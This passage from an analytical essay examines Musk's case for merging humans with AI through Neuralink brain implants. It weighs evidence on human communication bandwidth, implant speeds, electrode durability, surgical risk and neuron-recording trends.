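The announcement also said that AI should be as widely and evenly distributed as possible. In a copy that the Future of Life Institute, an organisation concerned with existential risk, published the same day, the founders wanted AI spread as widely "as is possible safely" (Conn, 2015, *OpenAI Announced*). OpenAI's own page no longer includes the word "safely". The change is small, but it relates to the main difficulty with the plan, which is that publishing discoveries also helps malicious people. Urban called this a serious concern. Musk had seen it too, and Digital Trends quotes him as telling Wired that you wouldn't want to give everyone a button that could do bad things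 to the world. The reply in Urban's essay was that openness would produce so many competing developers that none of them would get far ahead of the rest.

Musk himself tied the two projects together, telling Altman in 2016 that spreading AI widely "needs to be combined with" a fast interface to the cortex. According to Big Think's *Elon Musk*, another article on the Asilomar panel, he named the same two things as requirements for a good future and quoted Lord Acton, the nineteenth-century historian, on freedom as the distribution of power. Neither would work without the other. If everybody had a powerful AI but could reach it only by typing, by premise 3 each AI might still act independently of its user.

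### The deadline

Musk told Fridman that people needed a brain interface before the "singularity", "or at least not long after it". He used "singularity" to mean the arrival of superintelligence and the unpredictable period after it. He told Axios that symbiosis with AI was probably about a decade away.

How much extra time premise 7 allows depends on how fast AI improves once it matches people. At Asilomar, Musk said that an AI as smart as the most inventive human would be smarter than all of humanity within days. If so, "not long after" allows almost no extra time, and billions of people would need implants beforehand. If AI improved more slowly, people could catch up as they went along. Musk never said publicly how many people would need to have merged by the deadline, though the second half of premise 6 suggests that a few thousand early adopters would not be enough.

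### Three meanings of "merge"

Musk used "merge" to mean at least three things, often in the same statement. The first is keeping up in ability, so that a person with a fast link to AI could do much of what AI can do and would still be useful. The second is sharing control, with many people each directing some of the world's AI. The third is a person and an AI becoming one being, so that the AI has no separate interests.

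| Meaning of "merge" | What it is meant to prevent | Premises it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping up in ability | People becoming useless, like house cats | 1, 4, 5, 7 |
| Sharing control | A dictator or a monopoly | 1, 2 (monopoly), 4, 5, 6 (billions of people), 7 |
| Becoming one being | AI pursuing aims of its own | 1, 2 (AI's own aims), 3, 4, 5, 6 (AI as oneself), 7 |

The argument that merging would help people keep up with AI requires the fewest assumptions. On this argument, merging would be worth doing even if AI were perfectly harmless, because the worry is that AI will outclass people. The argument does need a slightly different version of premise 4, in which slow communication limits how much people can achieve with AI, regardless of how it affects the AI's loyalty.

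Sharing control is a political idea. It requires a very large number of people to have the link, and it requires each person to direct the AI rather than the reverse. They don't need to feel that the AI is part of them, just as a manager can direct a department without seeing it as part of herself.

Becoming one being is the only meaning of merging that deals directly with an AI that turns on its makers. It also assumes the most, since it needs premise 3 and the strange first half of premise 6. When Musk told Altman that merging would solve the control problem because "we are the AI, collectively", he combined this meaning with the political one. "We are the AI" describes a single being, while "collectively" concerns who holds power.

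The difference affects what would count as evidence. In 2024 Musk predicted that a person with a Neuralink chip would beat a professional video-game player within a few years (Ma, *Elon Musk says a person with a Neuralink chip could beat a pro gamer*, 2024). Such a win would be some evidence for premise 5 and for keeping up in ability. It would not show whether power would stay spread out, or whether an AI would come to share its user's aims.

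### "Directionally correct"

Urban objected to Musk that even with a whole-brain interface, there would be a vast difference between how fast a person and a computer think. Bandwidth measures how much information the interface can carry, not how quickly the brain can process it, so a person with a perfect link might still be slower than the computer.

Musk didn't dispute this, but replied that raising bandwidth by orders of magnitude would make things better. "Does it solve all problems? No," he said, but it was "directionally correct", and he asked why anyone would go in any other direction. This is a much weaker claim than the one he had made to Altman, because people with faster links could be safer than people with slower ones and still not be safe.

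The weaker claim is easier to defend if each improvement in bandwidth makes people somewhat safer. But Musk had told Urban that with very low bandwidth, integration with AI would be "kind of pointless". If a link does no good below some minimum speed, a thousandfold improvement could be in the right direction and still achieve nothing. Musk gave no figure for that minimum.

He made other concessions over the years. He told Altman that he wasn't advocating a merger, only describing the best alternative he could think of, and that somebody else might come up with a better one. He told Rogan that AI would certainly be outside human control, and that merging was "probably the best for us" because "if you can't beat it, join it". These remarks are hard to reconcile with solving the control problem, unless he meant that a person who had become one being with an AI would no longer need to control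 it.

In 2019 Fridman asked whether Neuralink could really let people merge with AI. Musk said the chance was "above zero percent". He added that it might once have been one in a million and could improve to one in a thousand and eventually one in ten, depending on how fast Neuralink made progress. If the alternative is extinction, a small chance of avoiding it may be worth a lot of money, but only if there is no better use for the money and the talent. Earlier in the same interview, Fridman had asked him to choose between AI safety research, settling other planets and merging with AI. Musk answered that AI safety was short of investment and that governments should set up an agency to oversee AI. He discussed merging only after Fridman brought it up again.

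## Is slow communication what holds people back?

Premise 4 attributes the gap between people and AI to bandwidth, especially to how slowly people get information out of their heads. Bostrom had already considered brain implants in the second chapter of *Superintelligence* as one of several possible routes to an intelligence far above human level, and he thought they were unlikely to produce one.

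### Bostrom's objections

Bostrom objected partly to the surgery, since electrodes can shift, cause bleeding or lead to infection. In one study of people with Parkinson's disease, those with deep brain implants did worse than a comparison group on tests of verbal fluency, attention and memory. A healthy person would want a very large benefit in return for such risks, and Bostrom doubted that implants could offer much that people couldn't get more cheaply and safely by using their eyes and hands with an external computer.

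Bostrom's other objections were about where the bottleneck is. By his figure, the retina sends the brain nearly 10 million bits per second, and an implant would have to compete with both the retina and the large area of visual cortex that specialises in interpreting its signals. Even if an implant delivered data faster, people would think and learn only a little faster, because the rest of the brain would still have to interpret the data. *SRG 4*, a 2014 guide for an online reading group on the book, says that brains are probably bottlenecked in other ways too. Removing those bottlenecks would mean upgrading almost the whole brain. Bostrom pointed out that an artificial replacement for almost the whole brain would amount to a human-level AI, which would not need to be inside a skull.

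Most of this is about data entering the brain, whereas Musk complained about data leaving it. The millions of bits that the eye takes in don't help anyone reply. Musk could therefore have accepted all of Bostrom's figures and still wanted an implant, as long as he assumed that the brain produces thoughts much faster than the mouth and hands can express them.

### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister, two neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology, later challenged that assumption. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024) reviews nearly a century of measurements to estimate how much information people use when they act, perceive or remember. They work out how many different things a person could do in a given time, ignoring variations that make no difference to the task. For example, a typist copying a manuscript may hit a key harder than usual or yawn, but neither counts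 because the text comes out the same.

What counts is which character comes next. If all 26 letters were equally likely, each would carry almost five bits. But English is so predictable that a reader can usually guess the next letter, and the true figure is only about one bit per character. A very fast typist manages 120 words a minute, which is two words a second. At five characters a word, that gives:

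2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second

Meister described the result another way in The Transmitter's interview *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*. He said the typist could produce any one of about 1,000 strings of letters in the next second. Ten yes-or-no questions are enough to identify one string out of 1,024.

By the same calculation, someone typing on a phone with two thumbs at 38 words a minute produces about 3 bits per second. Musk was therefore right that thumbs are slow, but in this example a very fast typist using ten fingers is about three times as fast. Most people are not very fast typists. Volunteers in a Finnish study of 168,000 people averaged 51 words a minute, according to The New York Times (2024), which is about 4 bits per second.

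Fingers might still be what limits the typist, so Zheng and Meister looked for tasks that rely less on them. English narration at a comfortable 160 words a minute carries 13 bits per second. They also considered blindfolded speedcubing, which separates looking from moving because a competitor inspects a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. In 2023 Tommy Cherry set a record of 12.78 seconds, about 5.5 of which he spent looking. Identifying a cube's arrangement takes about 65 bits, so he took in information at 11.8 bits per second. He spent a similar amount of time turning the cube, and would have spent much longer if his hands had been a serious bottleneck.

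Memory contests gave similar results. One champion memorized the order of a shuffled pack of cards in under 13 seconds, a rate of nearly 18 bits per second. Another studied pages of ones and zeros for five minutes and recalled 1,467 of them, a rate of about 5 bits per second.

The senses take in information much faster. Zheng and Meister estimate that a single cone cell, one of the eye's light detectors, can transmit about 270 bits per second, so the six million cones in each eye can transmit about 1.6 billion. If sensory input is rounded to a billion bits per second, people use about one bit in every 100 million for what they are doing. Zheng and Meister call this ratio perhaps the largest unexplained number in brain science. They suspect it arises partly because the senses handle many things in parallel while thought handles one at a time, as when even chess grandmasters consider possible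 moves one after another.

In a section of their paper titled "The Musk illusion", Zheng and Meister quote Musk saying in 2018, "You just can't communicate through your fingers. It's just too slow." They think he was misled by a common feeling that the mind holds far more than it can express. A person could have any of about a thousand thoughts in the next second, so it feels as though all of them are already there, but they come one at a time. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer through an implant at about 10 bits per second, and they say he might as well use a telephone.

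Nobody has tested that prediction on a healthy person. If it is right, a perfect implant would triple the output of someone typing with two thumbs but would not help someone who already talks at a normal speed. Musk had told Urban to expect an improvement of "many orders of magnitude".

### Which signals count

Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times that Zheng and Meister had left out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or catch themselves when they trip. Including those signals, he said, would produce a "vastly higher bit rate". But for conscious tasks and memories, he found their argument "pretty airtight".

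Paradromics, a Texas company that makes a rival to Neuralink's implant, has tried to put a number on posture. It took 14 major groups of joints, allowed each only ten positions, and sampled them ten times a second:

14 joints × log₂(10) bits × 10 samples per second ≈ 465 bits per second

Real joints can take up many more than ten positions. Paradromics concludes that if the body can express far more than the mind can direct, then the mind is limiting the body. Even though it sells high-bandwidth implants, the company says this seems to upend the idea that BCIs will let people transcend themselves by removing a bottleneck in communication.

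In another reply, Paradromics objects that such estimates rely on simple tasks. Someone who has to shoot left for a cat and right for a dog produces one bit per picture, but the brain is also processing the color and detail of the scene and shifting attention between the screen and the targets. The company has a commercial reason to say that implants need to record all of this, though its observation about the brain is fair.

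The estimate also varies with the unit that researchers count. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison* (2025) cites one study that put speech at about 39 bits per second by counting sounds, and another that put it at about 13 by counting words. Zheng and Meister's own table includes the 39, along with 28 to 45 for reading and 30 to 50 for recognising objects. Other methods give lower figures. In *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task*, Wu, Dufford and colleagues (2016) varied how uncertain a stimulus was and how long people saw it, then measured how often they answered correctly. They estimated that cognitive control, the ability to select and prioritise information, handles 3 to 4 bits per second. The figure of ten is best read as a range from a few bits per second to a few dozen.

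The dispute is mostly about whether to count everything the nervous system does or only what a person deliberately chooses. Both quantities are real, but the second matters more for a merger with AI, because the point was to let people's wishes shape what the AI does, and the signals that keep someone from falling over don't convey those wishes. The critics disagree little with Zheng and Meister about this narrower quantity. Even the highest figure in the table, 50 bits per second, is far below the thousands that Musk's argument seems to require.

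Musk could still be right, because every measurement on the list depends on behavior. Even a memory champion eventually has to say or write down the answer. A faster inner stream of plans and ideas would not show up in these measurements if it never reached behavior. Jiang (2026) accepts this in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* and writes that the size of any such stream "remains an empirical question".

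Jiang doubts that it is very large, partly for evolutionary reasons. Mammals' brains vary several thousandfold in volume, but their electrical rhythms have stayed at similar frequencies. One proposed explanation is that muscles work at about the same speed in all mammals, and the brain has to match their timing. A brain that evolved to control a body would have had little use for intentions that arrived a thousand times faster than the body could carry them out. The argument is plausible but indirect, and nobody has measured the inner stream itself.

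### What a perfect link would save

Suppose that people do have thoughts waiting to get out, and that an implant could transmit them instantly. How much that would help depends on how much of their time they spend on output. Computer engineers use a formula for this called Amdahl's law:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − p + p ÷ s)

Here p is the share of the time that output takes, and s is how many times faster the new link is. If a person spends 12 minutes of an hour-long task typing and the other 48 reading, thinking and deciding, p is 0.2. With an infinitely fast link, p ÷ s falls to zero, but the task still takes 48 minutes, a speed-up of 1 ÷ 0.8, or 1.25 times.

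A link only three times faster would cut the typing to four minutes and the whole task to 52 minutes. Someone who types with two thumbs could get most of the benefit by dictating or learning to type very fast.

The one-fifth figure is only an assumption, and it can be far too low for people with paralysis. Someone who types eight words a minute may spend nine-tenths of a writing task on output, in which case an infinitely fast link would make the task ten times faster. The same formula explains why a BCI can help a paralyzed patient a great deal but offer a healthy person rather little.

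On Zheng and Meister's estimate, a faster link wouldn't do much about Musk's worry either, which was not about saving people time but that an AI would make thousands of decisions while its user was still typing a reply. At 10 bits per second, a person can make 36,000 bits' worth of choices in an hour, equivalent to about 7,200 words of English. An AI that became a thousand times faster would get no more guidance than that. The user would have to choose which few of its decisions to weigh in on, as the head of any large organisation does.

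Zheng and Meister suggest a way to control a machine with only a few bits of information. They point out that most paralysed people can hear and speak, so a patient could control a robotic exoskeleton with a few spoken words if the machine predicted the most likely requests. This could work well for fetching a drink, but it leaves more of the decisions to the machine, which is what Musk hoped to avoid with an AI.

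### How fast implants have become

By late 2026, the fastest implants for producing text decoded speech. The user tries to say a sentence, and software turns the accompanying brain activity into words. IT之家's *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (2026), a Chinese technology site's report on Neuralink's speech trial, says that one participant with ALS reached 75 words a minute in the first week. The trial will have about six participants and is mainly meant to check safety over the first year. Neuralink had not said what kind of test produced the 75-word figure or whether the speed had lasted.

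The man with ALS who used a speech implant at home for nearly two years was slower, but there is much more evidence about his results. Constantin (2026) reports in *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* that he was able to work full time.

Systems that decode hand movements produce text more slowly. Zheng and Meister cite one from 2021 in which a paralysed man imagined writing letters by hand. In a newer BrainGate system, users type on a standard keyboard layout. The second of the system's two participants had ALS and could not speak at all, according to Live in the Future, a website that compares these results.

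Neuralink's best-known results are for moving a cursor. *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* reports a speed of 8.0 bits per second in the first trial of its N1 implant, and notes that one participant used the device for 69 hours in a week. By January 2026 the company had 21 participants. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) reports that several had passed the 8 to 10 bits per second typical of able-bodied people using a mouse, and that a participant called Nick had exceeded 10 within a week.

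The largest figure, more than 200 bits per second, comes from Paradromics' *Think Fast*, which calls the company's device over 20 times faster than the first reported performance of implants like Neuralink's. Paradromics got this figure from tests on sheep, with implants that recorded activity in the part of the brain that responds to sound. Its poster on the tests gives averages of 201.9 and 230.1 bits per second for two animals.

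| Implant | Task | Participants | Reported rate | As text, at one bit per character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwriting decoder (2021) | Imagining handwriting | 1 person | 90 characters a minute | 1.5 bits per second |
| BrainGate keyboard (2026) | Typing on a standard layout | 2 people | 110 and 47 characters a minute | 1.8 and 0.8 |
| Academic speech decoder (2023) | Trying to speak | 1 person | 62 words a minute, 24% of words wrong | 5.2 |
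| UC Davis speech decoder (2026) | Trying to speak, at home | 1 person | 56 words a minute | 4.7 |
| Neuralink speech trial (2026) | Trying to speak | 1 person | 75 words a minute, 5.8% of words wrong | 6.3 |
| Neuralink cursor (2024–2026) | Clicking on squares | Several of 21 people | 8 to just over 10 bits per second | Does not apply |
| Paradromics | Hearing sounds | 2 sheep | 202 and 230 bits per second | Does not apply |

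The last column makes no deduction for errors, so it flatters the less accurate systems.

Ranking these devices by bits per second would be a mistake, because the number of bits a click counts for in a cursor test depends on how many squares the designers put on the screen. Neuralink's test, Webgrid, can use a 30 by 30 grid. Under the formula Pandarinath and colleagues used, each correct click on that grid counts for about 9.8 bits, so 10 bits per second means about one click a second. A typed letter, by contrast, counts for about one bit, because the reader could probably have guessed it.

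Measured communication speed can depend heavily on the task and the method of calculation. In 2017, the fastest BrainGate volunteer copied text at 39 characters a minute, or 0.65 bits per second by Zheng and Meister's method. With the same implant, he scored 3.7 bits per second on a grid of 36 squares, nearly six times as much.

Words per minute is also a flawed measure. Speech decoders clean up an uncertain signal with a language model, software that estimates which words are likely to follow one another, so some of the output comes from patterns in English. Error rates also depend on how many words the decoder has to choose from and what the user is trying to say. *Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026) warns that researchers can replicate an error rate only with matching data, vocabularies and tasks. A decoder that produces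 62 words a minute but gets about one in four wrong may be less useful than a slower one that rarely makes mistakes.

The sheep results measure something different. Researchers played sounds to the animals and calculated how much the recorded signals revealed about what they had heard. This is a reasonable way to test hardware, but the sheep weren't trying to communicate. *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026) nevertheless sets the 200 alongside Neuralink's cursor scores as though they measured the same thing. Jiang separates how much an electrode array can record, how much of that software can decode, and how much a person can confirm and express. The sheep experiment tested decoding, but only the amount a person can confirm and express shows how fast they could direct an AI. In September 2026 Paradromics announced that its first human participant had used its implant to speak with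 her grandchildren on the phone.

None of the text systems reaches the typist's 10 bits per second or the 13 of ordinary speech. People with implants can now control a cursor about as well as a typical mouse user, though a practised mouse user can do better. According to ElonX's *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?*, the highest Webgrid score at Neuralink is 17.1 bits per second, which someone there apparently set with an ordinary mouse. The implant results are remarkable for people who cannot move or speak, but the best cursor scores have only just reached the 10 bits per second that Zheng and Meister propose as a limit, so they don't yet show whether people with implants can go far beyond it. The speech decoders are slower, and most of them decode attempts to talk, so they are unlikely to reveal a stream of thought that runs much faster than talking.

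### What words leave out

Musk's best reply is about what language leaves out, rather than how slow it is. He argued, with his example of the bouquet, that most of a thought is lost when someone puts it into words. If so, counting the bits in typed English measures only what the typist expressed, not how much they left out, and a direct link might carry some of the rest.

There is some evidence that brain activity contains more than people express. Jiang lists what a high-bandwidth implant could detect with increasing precision, including movements a person is about to make, words they are preparing, mistakes they have noticed, and their mood or fatigue. Experimental decoders have recovered some of the meaning of sentences people heard or only imagined. Researchers have also used brain scans to reconstruct rough versions of films people were watching.

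But a vivid mental picture may contain less than it seems to. Zheng and Meister note that people feel they see a whole scene in sharp color, though their eyes resolve detail only near the center of their gaze. They mention a party trick in which dinner guests close their eyes, try to describe the room, and discover how little they took in. Similarly, someone who clearly pictures Musk's bouquet may be unable to say how many flowers it has, because they never imagined a particular number.

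A direct link would also need a common format. *SRG 4* reports Bostrom's view that "downloading" from one brain to another is infeasible because each brain represents concepts in its own way. Words are a format people already share, which makes up for some of the detail lost in using them. Jiang points out that a few words can also convey a great deal between people who share a background, because the listener supplies the rest.

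A forum post titled *telepathy is algorithmically easy* argues the opposite, that software could learn to translate between brains. It relies on a hypothetical device with about a million times the resolution of the implant behind the 62-words-a-minute result. One reader objected that a study cited in the post had only guessed which of ten short phrases a person had been told to say, with 68 percent accuracy. Reading an original thought would be much harder. Still, linking a brain to an AI should be easier than linking two brains, because the software could spend months learning how one person's brain works.

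Jiang raises a more basic difficulty. A link that sent everything would send things its user had not decided to say. A word that is active in the brain may be one of several the person is considering, and people often prepare a movement and then cancel it. A signal counts as communication only if the user recognises and approves it, and approval takes attention, which is slow.

An AI might still benefit from signals that nobody had approved. If it could detect a flash of unease at one of its plans, it could stop before the user typed "no". This comes closer to what Musk wanted than anything else a direct link might carry, because it would let people influence a fast machine without spelling out each wish. People would also have to rely on the AI to interpret the unease correctly and to care about it.

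All the human results in the table involve letters, words or cursor movements, which healthy people can produce without an implant. A test of Musk's idea would need something hard to put into words. Researchers could show a volunteer a thousand similar bouquets, ask them to picture one, and see whether an implant identified it sooner than a spoken description did. Identifying one bouquet among a thousand takes about ten bits, so by Zheng and Meister's estimate it should take about a second.

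## Did neuroscientists think it could be built in time?

Even if a faster link would make people safer, somebody would have to build it soon. Premise 5 is that implants can raise bandwidth by orders of magnitude, and premise 7 is that they can do so before superintelligence gets too far ahead. In April 2017, Musk told Urban that Neuralink aimed to bring a device for certain severe brain injuries to market in about four years, and that people with no disability would be able to use its implants in eight to ten.

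Later that month, MIT Technology Review's *With Neuralink, Elon Musk Promises Human-to-Human Telepathy. Don’t Believe It* called the timelines "pure malarkey". Most of the neuroscientists and entrepreneurs the magazine approached declined to comment because Neuralink had published no technical details. Grégoire Courtine, a neuroscientist at EPFL in Switzerland, said he knew too little to judge but was excited that Musk was investing in the field. Andrew Schwartz of the University of Pittsburgh, who had connected paralysed people to robotic arms, thought it wishful thinking to suppose that Musk and the other Silicon Valley newcomers knew what they were after.

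Neuroscientists had more evidence to assess in July 2019, when Neuralink presented its electrodes, chip and surgical robot, and in August 2020, when Musk showed a pig called Gertrude with a wireless implant. Most of the specialists who commented admired the engineering, but many doubted that it would achieve what Musk predicted.

### Threads, a robot and a wireless implant

BrainGate's chip was a rigid block of needles wired to a socket in the scalp. Neuralink replaced nearly all of this. Its electrodes lie along flexible threads made mostly of the polymer polyimide, with a thin gold or platinum conductor. Each thread is 4 to 6 micrometres wide, about a twentieth the width of a hair.

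A thread that soft would buckle if a surgeon tried to push it into the brain, so a robot hooks a needle through a loop at the thread's end, drives it into the cortex and pulls the needle back out, leaving the thread behind. The robot uses cameras to avoid blood vessels and can place six threads a minute. At full speed, it would need about eleven minutes to place the 64 threads in the current implant.

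The threads run to a disc about 23 millimetres across and roughly as thick as the skull, which fills the hole the surgeon cuts. A custom chip in the disc amplifies the signals and sends them wirelessly to a nearby computer, according to Scientific American. The wearer recharges the battery through the skin. Nothing sticks out of the scalp, so there is no socket like the one that irritated the skin of several BrainGate volunteers.

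Neuralink's 2019 design allowed for up to 3,072 electrodes, but a cable connected its test rats to the computer. The wireless implant has 1,024, and even those produce more data than it can send, so the radio link is a bottleneck whatever the limits of the brain. In May 2024 the company invited the public to find a way to compress its recordings more than 200-fold without losing any information. Roy van Rijn, a software consultant, called the target "just outlandish".

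In MIT Technology Review's *What's new and what isn't about Elon Musk's brain-computer interface* (2019), specialists assessed the system part by part. Andrew Hires, a biologist at the University of Southern California, said Neuralink had combined cutting-edge components in ways that academic teams had struggled to match. Schwartz had come to think better of the company, saying, "These guys mean business." His own laboratory's equipment was so complicated that his two volunteers couldn't take it home, and he thought Neuralink was working on the right engineering questions. *Neurologists aren't so sure about Elon Musk's Neuralink brain implant startup* (Morris, 2020) reports that Graeme Moffat of the University of Toronto saw "order of magnitude leaps" in the pig demonstration. Sergey Stavisky, a neuroscientist at Stanford, also thought the progress since 2019 was impressive.

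They were less impressed by its originality. Hires said the threads were at the state of the art "but not past it". Schwartz liked the robot but said it hadn't required a new invention. DARPA, the American military's research agency, pointed out that it had funded the robot's early development. Andrew Jackson, a professor of neural interfaces at Newcastle University, told reporters that 1,024 channels was "not that impressive these days", though he called the wireless electronics state of the art. *A pig now has one of his implants in its brain* (2020) quotes him calling the presentation "solid engineering but mediocre neuroscience". Musk replied on Twitter that academics tend to overvalue ideas and undervalue the work of bringing them to fruition.

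Researchers had been testing implants in paralysed people for about 15 years without producing one that a patient could buy, so a reliable version of an old idea would help those patients more than another new idea. But merging with AI requires far more than a well-made version of what BrainGate did. Adam Marblestone, a neuroscience theorist at DeepMind, compared Neuralink to a well-equipped mountaineering squad that still had to face the mountain.

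### Electrodes that last

An implant meant for ordinary life has to work for decades, but the brain corrodes fine wires, and electrodes damage the tissue around them. Jacob Robinson, an engineer at Rice University, reported Musk's admission in 2019 that the problem was "definitely not solved" and added that it was hard to speed up animal tests of how long a material lasts. MIT Technology Review's second critique, *Elon Musk’s Neuralink is neuroscience theater* (2020), said that making microwires that could last a decade might take years by itself.

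Flexible threads were supposed to irritate the brain less than rigid electrodes. The neurologist Steven Novella explained in NeuroLogica Blog's *Neuralink To Begin Human Trials* (2019) that the brain pulsates, so a rigid electrode shifts against the tissue around it, while a flexible one can move with the brain.

Neuralink's first patient showed that flexible threads could still come out of the brain. In January 2024, surgeons in Phoenix, Arizona, gave the implant to Noland Arbaugh, a 29-year-old who had been paralysed in a diving accident. Within months, most of the threads had slipped out of his cortex. Arbaugh said 85 percent had come out completely and his brain had moved about three times as much as Neuralink expected. The threads run from a disc in the skull into the brain, so they can slip out if the brain moves far enough away from the skull.

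If Arbaugh's figure is right, about ten threads stayed in place, with roughly 150 electrodes. Even so, changes to the software restored much of his lost control over the cursor. Signals from about 30 neurons in the motor cortex can be enough to steer a cursor, as MIT Technology Review had noted in 2019, so skilful cursor control is weak evidence that an implant can maintain the thousands of working channels that a merger would need.

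In August 2024, when surgeons operated on the second participant, known as Alex, they limited the brain's movement and placed the implant closer to its surface. Alex reportedly had no retraction afterward. The fix seems to have worked on a mechanical problem that appeared quickly, but corrosion and scarring develop more slowly. Arbaugh, the first participant, had had his implant for less than three years by November 2026, so none of Neuralink's human implants can reach the ten-year mark before 2034.

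### Surgery on people who are well

Kenneth Shepard, who researches BCIs at Columbia University, said in Axios' *Elon Musk's plan to merge with AI* in 2019 that the benefits of an implant must far outweigh the risks before the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. "And anything that requires surgical implantation comes with a lot of risk," he said. He thought treatments for paralysis or blindness had a much better chance, and called implants for healthy people a long shot in the near future.

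Surgery would be about as risky for a healthy volunteer as for a paralysed one, but with the implants of 2026 the healthy volunteer would gain only a cursor about as fast as an ordinary mouse. A better implant could offer enough benefit to justify the risk, but its makers would need evidence of that benefit before they could justify operating on healthy people, and they could hardly collect that evidence without operating on them.

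Christopher Markou, then a doctoral student in law at Cambridge, similarly argued in Scientific American's *Neuralink Wants to Wire Your Brain to the Internet* that elective, non-medical brain surgery would raise different legal and ethical questions from an implant for epilepsy.

Urban expected people to get used to the idea. He noted that about 20,000 people a year had laser eye surgery when it was new, and that the number had since grown to two million. Musk also compared implants to eye surgery, telling Wait But Why that they would need a similar automated machine. He mentioned a less invasive device, too, which would enter through an artery in the leg and unfold inside the brain's blood vessels. Neuralink chose to open the skull instead. The comparison with eye surgery is weak for that reason, and because people who have the surgery usually have poor eyesight already. Hires said his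 wife had told him she wouldn't want an implant.

In 2017 MIT Technology Review knew of only one healthy person who had received a brain implant, a scientist who went to Central America to experiment on himself and suffered life-threatening complications. There is no public record of Neuralink implanting a device in a healthy person since then. It recruited people with paralysis from spinal cord injuries or ALS for its first trials. Precision Neuroscience, which Rapoport started after leaving Neuralink, has come closest to implanting healthy people. It has laid thin sheets of electrodes on the brains of people who could move and speak, but they were neurosurgery patients who were having operations for other reasons.

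### Reading a thought

Jackson's complaint about mediocre neuroscience was about what the signals mean. He told reporters that recording brain cells is very different from reading thoughts, especially for higher mental functions, which scientists understand less well than movement. Christof Koch of the Allen Institute for Brain Science in Seattle told Fortune that Tesla and SpaceX had faced problems of technology and infrastructure, while Neuralink's were "fundamental science problems." John Krakauer, a neuroscientist at Johns Hopkins University, said the field was nowhere near Musk's goals, according to Digital Trends' *Here’s what a neuroscientist really thinks about Elon Musk’s Neuralink* (2020).

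Sabes had already replied to this objection in 2017. He told Wait But Why that Neuralink didn't need to understand the brain before interacting with it, and would be in trouble if it did. "Being able to read it out is an engineering problem," he said, and explaining how the neurons produce the signal is a separate one. He expected scientists to learn about the brain from the engineering, much as the best Go players had learned new strategies from AlphaGo. Schwartz and Hires could probably have agreed with most of this, since researchers in their field had decoded arm movements without a full theory of the motor cortex.

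Sabes has turned out to be largely right about movement and speech. Nobody can fully explain how the brain produces a sentence, yet decoders now turn attempted speech into text at 56 to 75 words a minute. Novella had predicted in 2019 that progress in machine learning would keep the software well ahead of the hardware.

But these decoders learn from examples where someone knows the right answer. In the first BrainGate trial, the technician's cursor showed what movement the volunteer was imagining. A speech decoder can learn from a sentence that the user sees on a screen and tries to say. Nobody can supply the right output for a half-formed worry about what an AI is planning. The user could describe the worry in words, but the decoder would then learn to predict the description, and Musk wanted the link because he thought words lose most of a thought. Sabes's reply works well for a device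 that restores speech, but much less well for one meant to go beyond it.

Urban saw part of this problem. He wrote that existing decoders matched firing patterns to simple commands, like a translator who swaps words between two dictionaries without understanding either language. He thought that making sense of a million neurons would take a big leap in machine learning. Machine learning has since made such a leap with text, by training on enormous amounts of it without labels. Something similar might work for brain recordings, but only a small number of people have implants that researchers can record from.

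### Putting information in

Jackson considered writing to the brain "even more questionable" than reading thoughts, because electrical stimulation has fundamental limits in targeting particular networks of neurons. In 2020 Musk had said that people would be able to save their memories and replay them. Writing to the brain also matters to premise 6. For an AI to feel like part of a person, its output has to reach the brain, and if it arrives as text or speech, the person will probably experience it as something outside themselves.

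Stimulating the brain with electrodes can produce simple sensations. *Silicon Valley new focus on brain computer interface*, a 2018 journal article, describes earlier experiments in which researchers stimulated the visual cortex of blind volunteers through electrodes on its surface, and the volunteers learned to recognise simple objects. Vision is a relatively easy case because scientists have mapped the visual cortex well. They have no comparable map of where to stimulate the brain to give someone a fact or an idea.

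The novelist and technologist Ramez Naam helped Urban to sort the possibilities into four levels:

1. A person asks for a fact, and the answer appears as text in their mind's eye.
2. A second after asking, they simply know it, as if they had remembered it.
3. They know it the moment they want it, and can't tell whether it came from their own memory or the internet.
4. They understand something complex, such as the whole of *Moby-Dick*, as though they had read it.

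Naam thought engineers could eventually reach all four, though the last would take a very long time if it ever happened. Only the first resembles anything stimulation has achieved, and a phone already does it. Musk's "it's you" seems to describe the third or fourth.

More electrodes won't necessarily close this gap. The 2020 critique argued that even to treat depression, doctors often need to know what causes the illness, not ten times as many electrodes. BrainFacts (2021), a public information site from the Society for Neuroscience, also said neuroscientists did not yet understand many brain functions and disorders well enough.

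### From 500 neurons to a million

Neuralink's team told Urban that an interface would need to record about a million neurons at once to really change the world. He had also heard that 100,000 would be enough for many useful devices. The most that researchers could record in 2017, by his account, was about 500. The number of doublings needed to get from there to a million is:

log₂(1,000,000 ÷ 500) = log₂(2,000) ≈ 11

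The date then depends on how long each doubling takes. Transistor counts had doubled about every 18 months, and at that rate the eleven doublings would take 16.5 years and end around 2034. But in 2011 two neuroscientists, Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording, had measured the trend in how many neurons could be recorded at once. According to Musacchio (2026), in *Revisiting the Moore’s law of Neuroscience, 15 years later*, they plotted the counts from 56 studies going back to the 1950s and found that the number had doubled every 7.4 years, give or take 0.4. At that rate, eleven doublings would take 81 years and end around 2098, and recording every neuron in a human brain would take until about 2225.

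Urban treated the difference between the two rates as the main problem for Neuralink to solve. He hoped for a breakthrough like the integrated circuit, which let engineers put more and more transistors on a chip.

Stevenson and Kording also predicted that within 15 years researchers would be recording about 1,000 neurons at once, and researchers now do this routinely in animals. The trend may have sped up a little. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) puts the doubling time for electrode recordings since 1990 at 5.2 years, and reports that Stevenson has lowered his estimate to six years.

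| Time to double | Basis | Neurons at once by late 2026, starting from 500 in 2017 | Year it reaches a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months | Transistors on computer chips | About 40,000 | 2034 |
| 5.2 years | Electrode recordings since 1990 | About 1,800 | 2074 |
| 6 years | Stevenson's later estimate | About 1,500 | 2083 |
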